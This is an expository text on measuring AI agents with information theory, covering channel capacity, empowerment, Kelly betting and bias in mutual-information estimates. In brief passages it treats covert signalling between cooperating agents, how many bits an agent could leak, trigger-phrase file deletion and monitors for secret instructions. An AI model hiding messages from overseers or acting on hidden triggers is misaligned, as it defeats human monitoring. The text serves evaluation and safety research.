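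But the first answer fails, and the second is unhelpful, if we change the example slightly. Suppose the actor also observes a second fair coin, which has no effect on the outcome. The outcome still copies the action.

| Actor | P | Choice | Effect | ΔH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observes nothing, flips a coin | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Observes a coin, ignores it and flips another | 1/3 | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 bit |
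| Matches the observed coin 90% of the time | 1/3 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | −0.47 bits |
| Always matches the observed coin | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The actor in the second row passes all three tests for agency although it ignores everything it observes. P is the same whether the actor ignores the observed coin, usually follows it or always follows it, so P does not measure responsiveness in this setting. P fell from 1/2 to 1/3 only because the researcher recorded an irrelevant observation, and recording more irrelevant coins would lower it to 1/4, then 1/5.

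A more basic problem with the asymmetry test is that ΔH would have the same value even if the outcomes were unrelated to anything the agent did. Expanding the conditional entropies gives ΔH = H(S′) − H(S,A), which compares the variety of outcomes with the variety of observation-action pairs. Recording outcomes in more detail can therefore change whether the test indicates agency.

The main empirical evidence is that P averaged 0.33 in 21 trained controllers of a simulated running robot, compared with about 0.48 for a double pendulum, which takes no actions. *The Informational Cost of Agency* attributes the gap to responsive action, but there are simpler explanations. The pendulum data have 1,000 readings a second, so each state is nearly a copy of the last, and two identical variables give P = 1/2. Three identical variables give P = 1/3, as in the last row of the table.

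The robot result could also come from sparse data. The researchers estimated P from windows of 300 steps, using symbols that combined several variables. If the symbols for S, A and S′ rarely repeated within a window, each estimated entropy would be close to log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. The estimated mutual information would also be about 8.2 bits, and P would be about 1/3 whatever the robot did. Shuffling the outcomes within each window would test this, because P would stay near 1/3 if sparse data were the cause.

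P may still be useful as an alarm. The researchers disturbed the robots in 168 trials, for instance by adding sensor noise, and raised an alarm when a measure moved more than three standard deviations from its baseline. P alone detected 73.2% of the disturbances, compared with 44.0% for the robot's reward. However, each trial had about 700 windows after the disturbance began, and a normally distributed measure that did not react to the disturbance would on average cross the threshold about twice in that many windows. The companion paper acknowledges that it has no dedicated analysis of false alarms, so the detection rates are hard to interpret. The paper also treats both a fall in P (lost coherence) and a rise (rigidity) as faults, so the alarm results cannot show that a higher P means a better grip on the environment.

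## Channel capacity and what gives a bit its meaning

Mutual information changes with how often a researcher uses each test condition, even if the agent stays the same. Channel capacity removes this dependence by taking the largest mutual information that any mix of conditions can give:

C = max I(X;Y), where the maximum runs over all input distributions p(x)

Suppose an agent never asks for confirmation under condition A and asks in 50% of runs under condition B. If runs are split evenly between the conditions, it asks in 25% of all runs, and the mutual information is 0.811 − 0.500 = 0.311 bits. Mutual information is highest when 40% of runs are in B. The agent then asks in 20% of all runs, and the channel capacity is 0.722 − 0.400 = 0.322 bits.

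Capacity depends only on the behavioral rates under each condition, so it is easier to compare across experiments than mutual information. Adding nine paraphrases of A that produce the same behavior as A lowers the mutual information when all conditions are weighted equally, but leaves the capacity at 0.322 bits. The agent that deletes files only when it sees a trigger phrase has a capacity of 1 bit, however rare the phrase is. But capacity does not correct for rare behavior, so deletion rates of 0% and 2% give only 0.011 bits.

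Capacity is the most information a person could convey through an agent's behavior by controlling the conditions. The mix of conditions that achieves it may look nothing like the agent's ordinary use. Capacity therefore suits a study of hidden signals between cooperating agents, but it is a poor measure of how much ordinary users affect an agent, since they don't choose their requests to maximize mutual information.

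### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

With two conditions, a researcher can find the best split by trying many of them. With more, the usual method is an algorithm that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It uses D(x), the departure of behavior under condition x from behavior across all runs. The steps are:

1. Start with any mix that gives every condition some weight.
2. Calculate the overall rates for that mix, and then D(x) for each condition.
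3. Multiply each condition's weight by 2 to the power D(x), and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the largest D(x) is close enough to the mutual information.

For the 0%/50% agent, the algorithm runs as follows:

| Runs in B | D for A | D for B | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 46.4% | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
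| 44.1% | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
| 40% (limit) | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

At the start, behavior under A differs more from the overall rates than behavior under B does, so A gains weight. This moves the overall rates toward A's, which lowers A's D and raises B's. At the best mix, every condition with any weight has the same D, which equals the capacity. The capacity always lies between the current mutual information and the largest D(x), so a researcher can stop after two updates and know that it is between 0.320 and 0.359 bits.

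The best mix of runs often gives only slightly more mutual information than an even split. For the agent with rates of 10% and 30%, the best mix has 46.6% of runs in B, and the gain is less than 1%.

### What the coding theorem assumes

A theorem that Shannon published in 1948 gives a capacity of 0.322 bits a precise meaning. If a sender can use a channel many times, then for any rate below capacity there are codes that transmit with as few errors as the sender likes, but no code can do this at a rate above capacity. A person who sets the conditions for the 0%/50% agent could therefore send a string of binary digits to someone who sees only the agent's behavior, using about 3.1 runs per digit.

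Simple codes are much slower. The sender could use ten runs under A for a 0 and ten under B for a 1. The receiver would misread a 1 only if the agent never asked in ten runs, which happens about one time in a thousand, but each digit would take ten runs. To get close to 3.1 runs per digit, the sender has to spread a long message over many runs, in a pattern agreed on with the receiver in advance.

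In its basic form, the theorem also assumes that the channel is fixed, meaning that the rates are the same in every run, whatever happened earlier. Retraining can break this assumption. Suppose an update reverses the agent's behavior, so that it now asks in 50% of runs under A and never under B. A researcher who pools equal numbers of runs from before and after the update will find a rate of 25% under both conditions and a capacity of zero. Each version still has a capacity of 0.322 bits for anyone who knows which version is running.

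Memory can make the calculated capacity too high or too low. Suppose the agent's first decision in a session follows the usual rates, but then it repeats that decision for the rest of the session. Ten uses in one session can carry at most 0.322 bits in total, instead of 3.22. Suppose instead that the agent always asks when it meets condition B twice in a row. A sender could then use AA for a 0 and BB for a 1 and transmit half a bit per use without error, although fresh sessions would still give rates of 0% and 50%.

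The theorem shows only that a good code exists, but agents that adapt also have to find one and keep to it. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents invent a code over 200 rounds. In each round, the sender saw one of eight objects and sent a short string of symbols, and the receiver tried to pick that object out of four candidates. Both agents could see the previous 20 rounds, and in some games each also kept a private notebook. The table gives the receiver's accuracy over the final 50 rounds, where guessing would give 25%.

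| Possible messages | Most a message can carry | Accuracy with notebook | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 bits | 54% | 54% |
| 25 | 4.6 bits | 87% | 75% |
| 64 | 6 bits | 76% | 58% |

Eight messages are enough for a perfect code, but the agents rarely found one. If a sender used one message for two objects early on, another message was left unused, and the two agents rarely agreed on using it to fix the clash. Some senders with notebooks also reassigned messages during a game, so what the receiver had learned earlier became misleading. The drops from 25 to 64 messages could be chance, since each average comes from three games. Still, the number of possible messages clearly does not predict how much the agents communicate.

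### Tested inputs and possible outputs

A capacity calculated from behavioral rates covers only the inputs that the researcher tested and the outputs that the researcher recorded. If someone finds an instruction C under which the 0%/50% agent always asks, the capacity rises from 0.322 bits to 1 bit, and the best mix uses only A and C. Recording the wording of the agent's questions could raise it further. With known rates, the calculated figure is therefore a lower limit on what the agent could transmit. (Estimates from few runs tend to be too high, so they don't provide even that.)

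Counting an agent's possible outputs gives an upper limit on its channel capacity without any runs. An agent that can produce only n different outputs can transmit at most log₂ n bits per use, whatever its inputs. The number of possible messages in the game that Talebirad and colleagues designed sets such a limit.

This upper limit is the more useful one for a safety guarantee. An agent that may answer only "yes" or "no" can leak at most 1 bit per answer, whatever it has learned, provided the receiver learns nothing from its timing or silence. The limit is not evidence of what an agent does communicate, because an agent that ignores its input has the same limit as one that reports it faithfully.

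### The accuracy shortcut

Researchers often skip the table of rates and convert accuracy into bits with the formula 1 − H(accuracy), where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with that probability. An accuracy of 90% becomes 0.531 bits. This equals the capacity only if the channel is symmetric, with two inputs, two outputs and the same error rate for each input. Shannon's telegraph line with one wrong digit in a hundred meets that condition.

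| Case | Accuracy | 1 − H(accuracy) | Mutual information | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally common inputs, each misread 10% of the time | 90% | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 0%/50% agent, even split, guessing B whenever it asks | 75% | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.322 |
| Output is always "A", and 90% of inputs are A | 90% | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equally common inputs, right 90% of the time and otherwise a visible failure | 90% | 0.531 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

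Constant output is the most serious case for research on agents. Suppose a monitoring program guesses from transcripts whether an agent received a secret instruction, and only 10% of runs contain one. A monitor that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, and the shortcut assigns it 0.531 bits.

If the inputs are equally common, the shortcut still gives a lower limit on the mutual information. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) uses it this way and is the source of the visible-failure case in the table. In that case, a person pursues one of two goals and attains it 90% of the time. A failure looks different from attaining either goal, so an observer learns 0.9 bits about which goal the person had, well above the lower limit of 0.531.

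The shortcut has a long record in research on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralyzed patients select letters through their brain activity. For N options and accuracy P, the formula there is

B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

The information transfer rate commonly used for brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) needs only the accuracy and the number of options, which *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* gives as its practical advantage. But *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* (Speier, Arnold and Pouratian, 2013) points out that it assumes that all characters are equally probable, that selections don't depend on earlier ones, and that an error is equally likely to produce any wrong character. English text violates the first two assumptions, and errors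 on these devices tend to fall near the intended letter.

They also show that the formula can give a higher score to a typist who makes mistakes. Suppose two people each type the same ten characters in ten minutes from a grid of 36. One makes no errors, and the other makes five and corrects each with a backspace and a new selection. The formula gives the accurate typist 5.2 bits a minute and the other 6.2, because the corrections count as extra selections. When Speier and colleagues rescored 11 published studies with several measures, the results of six depended on the measure used.

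The formula remains in use. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* converts the share of matching pixels between two images into bits per pixel and multiplies the result by the number of pixels. If 95% of the target image is white, an all-white image would score 0.71 bits per pixel.

*Effect of Distracting Background Speech in an Auditory Brain–Computer Interface* sets the bit rate to zero when accuracy with four options is below chance (25%), because the formula would otherwise give a positive rate for wrong answers. But a device that always avoids the right option still provides 0.415 bits per selection, because each selection rules out one of the four options. Setting the rate to zero makes sense if the construct is successful communication, but the result is no longer mutual information.

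### Empowerment and safety

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) use channel capacity to measure an agent's control over its surroundings. They treat the agent's next n actions as the input of a channel and its sensor reading n steps later as the output, and define empowerment as the capacity of that channel. If each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. For example, suppose an agent on an open grid can sense its position and, at each step, either stay put or move to one of four neighboring squares. It can reach 13 squares in two steps, so its two-step empowerment is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. If it were walled into one square, its empowerment would be zero.

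The definition has an advantage over observed mutual information because it assumes the agent is free to choose any sequence of actions. This excludes dependence that arises because an outside event affects both action and sensor. However, the definition measures the agent's potential rather than what it does. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction by Salge, Glackin and Polani, notes that an agent that seeks empowerment does not choose its actions from the distribution that achieves the capacity.

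*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the agent's own choices instead. Its "effective empowerment" is the mutual information between an agent's action and a later state, given the current state. This correlated strongly with average reward in text games and in web and tool-use tasks, which is good convergent evidence, since the estimate doesn't use the rewards. But it is not a capacity, and an agent that always made the same best move in each state would score zero. This didn't happen in the text games because random goals kept even good players' moves varied.

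An agent's sensors determine what counts as control. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, an agent lives in the dark and can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. The flash counts toward its empowerment even if it is useless. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend the point to a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. An assistant has two settings: in one, the person can flip any of seven irrelevant switches but cannot reach any goal, and in the other, the switches are frozen and every goal is attainable. The person's empowerment is 9 bits in the first setting and 3.7 bits in the second, so an assistant that maximized it would choose the first.

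Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, use empowerment to measure safety for robots that navigate around obstacles. They have to change the definition because a robot whose position is continuous and whose actions have exact results can reach infinitely many distinguishable positions, which makes the capacity infinite. Adding a little sensor noise, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does, makes the capacity finite, but the number of bits then depends on the noise. For one continuous variable, halving a small amount of noise adds about 1 bit. Daubt and Redder observe that small noise of the same size everywhere doesn't affect which states score highest, so they drop the noise term and keep the logarithm of the volume of space that the robot can reach within a fixed time without a collision.

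The usual reward for approaching the target is multiplied by log(c × volume), where volume is the space the robot can reach and c is a setting the user chooses. The log factor becomes negative when the volume falls below 1/c, so a lower c makes the robot more cautious. In simulated flights through 100 maps, a drone trained on the usual reward succeeded 82% of the time. Drones trained with the added factor succeeded 89% of the time at c = 10, 92% at c = 1 and 99% at c = 0.5. The drone trained at c = 0.5 took 7.6 seconds to clear the obstacle, compared with 6.6 seconds for the one trained on the usual reward.

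These results support reading the measure as room to maneuver, which plausibly helps a drone avoid walls. They don't show that empowerment works better than a simpler term, such as a penalty for flying close to obstacles, because Daubt and Redder didn't compare it with other methods. The measure's connection to safety also comes mostly from outside information theory, since the simulator labels certain flights as collisions and the calculation excludes them. A flight path over a crowd would count as free space unless someone labeled it unsafe.

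For other kinds of safety, the same number would mean the opposite. A large set of reachable futures is reassuring in a drone that must avoid a wall, but worrying in an agent that is supposed to stay under human control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues want to measure power partly to detect AI systems that are accumulating it.

### Kelly's gambler

The coding theorem gives bits a meaning only when someone uses a code. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) complained that engineers had designed radar detectors to maximize the transmission rate, although radar involves no coding. "Without further analysis such a procedure is unjustified," he wrote. The same objection applies to most measurements of agents, because they involve no coding either. Kelly went on to describe a case in which bits have a consequence without a code.

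A gambler receives the results of evenly matched baseball games over a private wire and can still bet at even odds. If the wire is always right, the gambler bets everything and doubles the money each time. If it is wrong 10% of the time, betting everything gives the highest expected wealth but leads to certain ruin if the betting continues. Suppose the gambler instead bets a fixed fraction f of the money each time. The long-run growth rate, in doublings per bet, is

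G = 0.9 log₂(1 + f) + 0.1 log₂(1 − f)

G is highest at f = 0.8, where it is 0.531, which means the money grows by about 45% per bet in the long run. This maximum equals the mutual information between the games and the wire's reports.

Kelly proved that, for any number of outcomes, the gambler's best growth rate equals the mutual information if the odds match the true probabilities. This is the mutual information at the actual frequencies, not the channel capacity, because the gambler doesn't choose who wins. The growth rate also shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for mutual information. If A wins 90% of the time, a wire that always transmits "A" is 90% accurate, but it earns the gambler nothing at odds that already reflect the 90%.

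Kelly states that the result requires the gambler to be able to reinvest winnings and vary the bets. A gambler who is limited to one dollar a week and cannot reinvest should maximize his expected winnings, and mutual information no longer measures what the wire is worth to him. The simple equality also fails if the bookmaker takes a cut. In practice, errors in the estimated probabilities matter too. *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on long series of bets, describes how the professional bettor Bill Benter staked only part of what Kelly's formula recommends because of such errors.

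### A test on language-model agents

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tests whether Kelly's link holds among agents that bet against one another, using copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Qian published the predictions and acceptable errors before the runs they covered, which is rare in this field and makes the results much easier to judge.

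In the main test, the state of the world was three random binary digits. Each agent received a signal about some of them and reported a probability for each of the eight possible states. Qian calculated each agent's "claimed information", meaning how far its reports departed from equal probabilities on average. He then calculated how fast its wealth would grow if it bet in proportion to its reports, with all bets going into a pool that the winners shared. He predicted that the difference in growth rate between two agents would equal the difference in their claimed information, which he called the gap law. The largest error was 46 millinats (0.046 nats), just inside the preregistered limit of 50.

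The gap law is close to a mathematical identity. The pool affects all agents equally, so it cancels when one agent's growth is subtracted from another's. If the reports are correct probabilities, the remaining terms equal the difference in information. Since Qian calculated both sides from the same reports, the test could fail only if the reports were poorly calibrated.

It was also a weak test of calibration. In each of the four arrangements of signals, every agent's signal carried the same amount of information, so the correct difference was zero for every pair. A nonzero difference appeared only in the arrangement where one agent was underconfident and claimed 1.301 nats for a signal that carried 1.386. That arrangement also produced the largest error, 0.046 nats, which is more than half of the 0.085-nat difference the law was supposed to predict.

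A designed control gives stronger evidence about the agents. One signal was a coin flip, and the other indicated whether the coin matched the state of the world. Each signal is useless alone, but together they reveal the state, a simple case of synergy. Agents that saw only one signal claimed no information. An agent that saw both made reports worth 0.621 nats, compared with a preregistered minimum of 0.347 and a possible maximum of 0.693, so it worked out most of what the combination implied. Qian had to collect these data twice because the original prompt told the agent that it could not see a signal it had just received.

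Agents placed their own bets in a separate market of 40 rounds. Three agents saw the same digit through sensors that were wrong 0%, 10% and 25% of the time. The agent with the perfect sensor ended with at least 99.9% of the wealth in all five runs. This shows that better information led to more wealth when agents chose their own bets, though Qian checked only the order of final wealth, not how much the agents' growth differed. Two agents with identical signals should have ended equally rich, but they did in only two of the four runs that could be scored. They tended to bet everything, so a single round in which their bets differed could permanently ruin one of them.

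The experiment also tested a prediction about misalignment from Qian's broader theory, *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026). Twenty agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One position, the target, gave a control bonus, while a competing reward rose toward a position 12 steps away. The theory predicted that the group's average distance from the target would vary smoothly, in proportion to the spread of the agents' positions times the strength of the competing reward, divided by the control bonus.

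The prediction did not apply to any of the 72 runs because the spread never exceeded 4.85, below the preregistered minimum of 5.31. In most runs, the agents all gathered in one place or nearly so. When the bonus exceeded the highest competing reward, every agent sat on the target. Otherwise, most groups settled near the competing reward, although under some conditions one run in eight ended near the target. The preregistered verdict was "cannot answer", which is weaker than a refutation. The results about wealth do not support the theory's account of misalignment. Testing that account properly would require a population whose members keep pursuing different goals.

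## Bias when mutual information is estimated from few runs

The agent that asks for confirmation in 10% of runs under condition A and 30% under B has a mutual information of 0.047 bits, calculated from its true rates. A researcher has only counts, and the plug-in estimator uses the observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities. With 20 runs under each condition, the estimate averages 0.069 bits over all possible results, nearly 50% above the true value.

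Chance usually produces some difference between the two observed rates, even if the agent ignores the condition. A difference in either direction makes the mutual information estimate positive, so these errors don't cancel out when a researcher averages over many experiments.

### How the bias arises

Sampling error lowers the estimated entropy of a yes-or-no behavior on average, because entropy is a concave function of the behavior's rate. Suppose the true rate is 30%, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits, and the observed rate is equally likely to be 20% or 40%. The estimated entropy is then either 0.722 or 0.971 bits, averaging only 0.846.

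The size of the error follows from an identity in Paninski's *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (2003), which remains the standard analysis of the problem. If p stands for the true probabilities and p̂ for the observed frequencies, then

H(p̂) = H(p) + Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) ln pᵢ − D(p̂‖p)

The middle sum averages zero, because observed frequencies are correct on average. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p̂ᵢ ln(p̂ᵢ/pᵢ), which is never negative, so the estimated entropy is too low on average. With many runs, D is close to ½ Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ. The average squared error of a frequency is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N for N independent runs, so each of the m possible outcomes adds an average of (1 − pᵢ)/N to the sum, which totals (m − 1)/N. The bias of the entropy estimate is therefore about −(m − 1)/(2N) nats.

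Mutual information is H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). For a table with r conditions and c behaviors, the three biases combine to give

−(r−1)/(2N) − (c−1)/(2N) + (rc−1)/(2N) = (r−1)(c−1)/(2N) nats

The joint distribution has the most possible outcomes, so the estimate of its entropy is the furthest below the true value, and subtracting that estimate makes the mutual information estimate too high. If the researcher fixes the number of runs under each condition, the estimate of H(X) has no error, but the bias in the mutual information estimate is nearly the same.

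For a 2-by-2 table with 40 runs, the formula gives a bias of 1/80 nats, or 0.018 bits, which is over a third of the true value of 0.047 bits. For a 10-by-10 table with 200 runs, it gives 81/400 nats, or 0.29 bits, even if the agent ignores the condition. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (Bâ, 2026) gives an example from car insurance, with three age groups and four levels of claim. The true mutual information is 0.0097 nats, and the bias with 100 drivers is about three times that, at 0.03 nats.

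The formula gives only the leading term of the bias, and it underestimates the total when runs are scarce. In the 2-by-2 example, the exact bias is 0.022 bits. In the 10-by-10 table, it is about 0.34 bits if all cells are equally likely, because 200 runs leave about 13 of the 100 cells empty.

The bias is small in many real experiments. Vaid compared two sets of instructions using 136 agents and estimated the mutual information at 0.155 bits. With that many agents, the bias is only about 0.005 bits.

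The bias can also be negative. Paninski points out that many cells of a table may be impossible, which reduces the error in the joint entropy. If only K cells can occur, the leading bias is (K − r − c + 1)/(2N). Suppose a researcher draws one of ten conditions at random for each run, and the agent's behavior always matches the condition. Then K is 10, and the leading bias is −9/(2N).

The harm from an upward bias depends on the claim. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses a plug-in estimate to monitor a dependence during model training, and calls the estimate conservative because it tends to be too high. That is reasonable when a researcher wants to show that little dependence remains, but the same bias favors a claim to have found communication between agents.

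### Testing for any dependence

The G-test, a long-established test of independence, takes this bias into account. Its statistic, G, is 2N times the plug-in estimate of mutual information in nats. If condition and behavior are independent and N is large, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (r−1)(c−1) degrees of freedom. The mean of that distribution is (r−1)(c−1), so the plug-in estimate averages about (r−1)(c−1)/(2N), which is the bias.

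For a 2-by-2 table, G has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. An estimate of 0.047 bits is 0.0324 nats, so with 40 runs G is 2 × 40 × 0.0324, or 2.6. The estimate matches the true value, but it does not show that the agent responds to the condition. With 40 runs, an estimate would have to reach 0.069 bits to be significant.

The chi-square cutoff already allows for the bias, so researchers don't need to subtract it before testing. Bâ derives this result, but earlier in the same paper recommends subtracting the bias to avoid false positives. Subtracting it while keeping the cutoff at 3.84 would make the test too strict, with a false-positive rate of 2.8% instead of 5%. The correction is useful for estimating the amount of dependence.

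The cutoff is unreliable when a behavior is rare. Suppose an agent is run several hundred times, half under each of two conditions, and deletes files in three runs, all under condition B. G is then about 4.2, which counts as significant. But if the condition made no difference, all three deletions would still fall under the same condition one time in four.

### Corrections and where they fail

The Miller–Madow correction subtracts the leading bias without changing the variance of the estimate. It works well when there are many more runs than cells, but the researcher has to know how many cells are possible. Counting only the cells that occurred can make the estimate worse. With 20 transcripts that all differ, ten under each condition, the plug-in estimate is 1 bit regardless of what the agent did. The corrections to H(Y) and H(X,Y) cancel because each has 20 observed outcomes, and the remaining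 correction to H(X) raises the estimate to 1.04 bits. The true value cannot be that high, because the condition has an entropy of only 1 bit. Paninski showed that when runs are extremely scarce, the correction recovers only half a nat of the missing entropy, however much is missing.

Smoothing adds a small number to every cell before calculating frequencies. Laplace's rule adds 1, and Jeffreys's adds ½. Each rule corresponds to a Dirichlet prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before seeing any data. If the agent acts in 2 of 20 runs under A and 6 of 20 under B, adding ½ to each cell lowers the estimate from 0.047 to 0.040 bits. But smoothing can also create dependence that isn't in the data. Suppose an agent never acts in 38 runs under A or in 2 runs under B. Adding ½ to each cell makes its rate 1.3% under A and 17% under B, and the estimate rises from 0 to 0.024 bits.

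With many categories, a smoothed estimate of entropy mostly reflects the prior until the data are plentiful. Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek, in *Entropy and Inference, Revisited*, calculated what each Dirichlet prior implies about entropy. With 1,000 categories, entropy can lie anywhere from 0 to about 10 bits, but under any one of these priors its standard deviation is at most about 0.6 bits. *Low probability states, data statistics, and entropy estimation* (2022) notes that such estimates can be wrong and still have low variance, so they look precise. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2015) proved that, whatever number is added to each count, smoothed estimates need many more runs than categories in the worst case, just as the plug-in estimate does.

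Nemenman and colleagues proposed what is now called the NSB estimator, which averages over Dirichlet priors that add different numbers to the category counts. The priors are weighted so that all values of entropy are about equally plausible before any data are seen. The estimator then gives more weight to the priors that fit the data better, which depends mainly on how often the same outcome comes up more than once. In three tests with 1,000 categories, the error fell to about 10% after 30 samples. The estimator did less well on a Zipf distribution, in which a category's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Word frequencies roughly follow that pattern, so this weakness matters for agents that produce text.

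A good estimator of entropy does not necessarily give a good estimator of mutual information. Archer, Park and Pillow (2013), in *Bayesian and Quasi-Bayesian Estimators for Mutual Information from Discrete Data*, combined NSB estimates of the separate entropies, which gives each entropy its own prior and makes the priors inconsistent with one another. In a 3-by-3 table of 14 observations, with ten in the middle cell and one in each of the four cells next to it, the plug-in estimate is 0.035 bits, but the NSB combinations give −0.05 or −0.07. Even so, combining the NSB estimates of the two marginal entropies and the joint entropy gave the best results overall in their simulations, better than their fully Bayesian estimator, which cannot go negative.

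Researchers often test an agent on many prompts and record a yes-or-no behavior. If they run 100 prompts once each and the agent acts in 20 of the runs, the plug-in estimate of the mutual information between prompt and behavior is 0.722 bits, the full entropy of the behavior, even if the agent acts at random regardless of the prompt. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables With Limited Samples* (Hernández and Samengo, 2019) presents an estimator for data in which one variable has many more possible values than the other. It relies on how consistently the agent behaves on the few prompts that occur more than once. It needs an accurate overall rate for the behavior and a number of runs at least of the order of √(e^H(X)), which is about 100 runs for 10,000 equally likely prompts. An experimenter who chooses the prompts can instead run each one several times.

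The bias can be estimated without a formula by shuffling the condition labels and recomputing the mutual information (surrogate data). If a behavior occurs in 2 of 20 runs under one condition and 6 of 20 under the other, the shuffled values average 0.019 bits, and subtracting that average from the estimate leaves 0.027. This is below the true value of 0.047 because the sample happened to match the true rates, and the correction is only meant to work on average. About 24% of shuffles give a value at least as high as the observed one, compared with 11% from the chi-square approximation. The shuffled figure is more trustworthy with so few actions, so it should replace the G cutoff for rare behaviors.

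The average shuffled value is the bias for an agent that ignores the condition, which may differ from the bias for the agent under study. Suppose an agent's behavior always matches the condition in 200 runs split evenly among ten conditions. The plug-in estimate is 3.32 bits, which is correct, but the shuffled values average 0.34 bits, so subtracting that average would give 2.98 bits. The adjusted score of Vinh and colleagues avoids this particular error by rescaling so that a perfect match still scores 1.

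Bootstrap intervals are the least suitable of these tools. The bootstrap draws new samples, with replacement, from the observed runs and recalculates the estimate each time. This treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and adds a second round of sampling error, so the recalculated values are biased twice. In the 10-by-10 table with 200 runs and no true dependence, the estimate averages 0.34 bits with a standard deviation of only about 0.05. An interval based on that spread would lie far above the true value of zero. Paninski found that such intervals usually miss the true value when there are many categories, and urged researchers to always report the number of categories and the number of samples.

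With two conditions and a yes-or-no behavior, a confidence interval for the difference in rates is a better choice than an estimate of mutual information. If the behavior occurs in 2 of 20 runs under one condition and 6 of 20 under the other, the usual 95% interval is about −4 to +44 percentage points. Readers can see that the interval includes zero, so the experiment has not settled whether the condition matters.

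### Why no estimator works everywhere

Paninski proved that no unbiased estimator of entropy or mutual information exists. With N independent runs, the probability of any particular set of results is a polynomial in the true probabilities. The average of any estimator is a weighted sum of these polynomials, so it is also a polynomial. Entropy and mutual information contain logarithms and are not polynomials, so no estimator's average can equal either of them for every distribution.

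If an estimator of mutual information stays within the possible range and is never too high on average, it must always return zero. When the true value is zero, the estimator's average must also be zero, and because it can't return negative values, it can't return positive ones either. Paninski proved that if the number of categories grows sufficiently faster than the number of runs, no estimator of entropy converges to the true value for all distributions. Every estimator that works with scarce data therefore relies on some assumption about the distribution, which researchers should state.

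Detecting dependence takes far fewer runs than measuring it. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, studied how many samples a test needs to distinguish a mutual information of zero from one of at least ε. For a table with r conditions and c behaviors, where r is at least c, the number grows in proportion to the smaller of

r^(3/4) c^(1/4) / ε  and  r^(2/3) c^(1/3) / ε^(4/3)

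apart from logarithmic factors. They proved that this many samples is enough and that no test can manage with substantially fewer. For a table with d conditions and d behaviors, the requirement grows in proportion to d when ε is small.

Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014) showed in *Beyond Maximum Likelihood* that, with d conditions and d behaviors, the plug-in method needs a number of samples proportional to d² in the worst case to estimate mutual information, while the best possible estimator needs a number proportional to d²/ln d. Doubling both the conditions and the behaviors therefore roughly doubles the runs needed to detect dependence, but quadruples the runs the plug-in method needs to measure it. These results describe only how the number of runs needed grows, because the constants are unknown or depend on the method.

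The improved estimator can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In one simulation, Jiao and colleagues used estimates of mutual information to work out which of seven variables, each with 200 possible values, were directly linked. The method found every link with slightly more than 5,000 samples when it used the improved estimator, but needed more than 25,000 with the plug-in estimator.

### Problems typical of agent data

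All these formulas assume independent runs, but turns within a session usually depend on one another. Suppose an agent decides on its first turn whether to ask for confirmation and repeats that choice for the other nine. A researcher records ten sessions under each condition, and the agent asks in one session under A and three under B. Counting turns gives 10 of 100 under A and 30 of 100 under B, so G is 13, and a value that large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. Counting sessions gives a G of 1.3, which is far from significant. The estimate is 0.047 bits either way, but its bias depends on the number of sessions rather than turns.

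The agent's choices within a session may also be only partly alike. If the correlation between turns is ρ and every turn in a session has the same condition, k turns are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent runs. With ten turns per session and a correlation of 0.2, the 200 turns are equivalent to about 71 runs. Condition labels have to be shuffled by whole session, because shuffling individual turns would break up the repetition within sessions and make the surrogate values too low.

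A dangerous behavior may also never occur in the test. If an agent deletes files at rate p, the chance of no deletions in N runs is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives about ln(1/η)/p as the number of runs needed to observe a behavior of rate p at least once with probability 1 − η. If there are no deletions in 100 runs under each condition, the plug-in mutual information is exactly zero. Yet the results are compatible with rates of 0% under A and 3% under B, which would give 0.015 bits and an uncertainty coefficient of 0.13. None of the corrections can reveal this possible difference, and shuffling the data gives only zeros. The researcher should report the upper limit on each rate instead.

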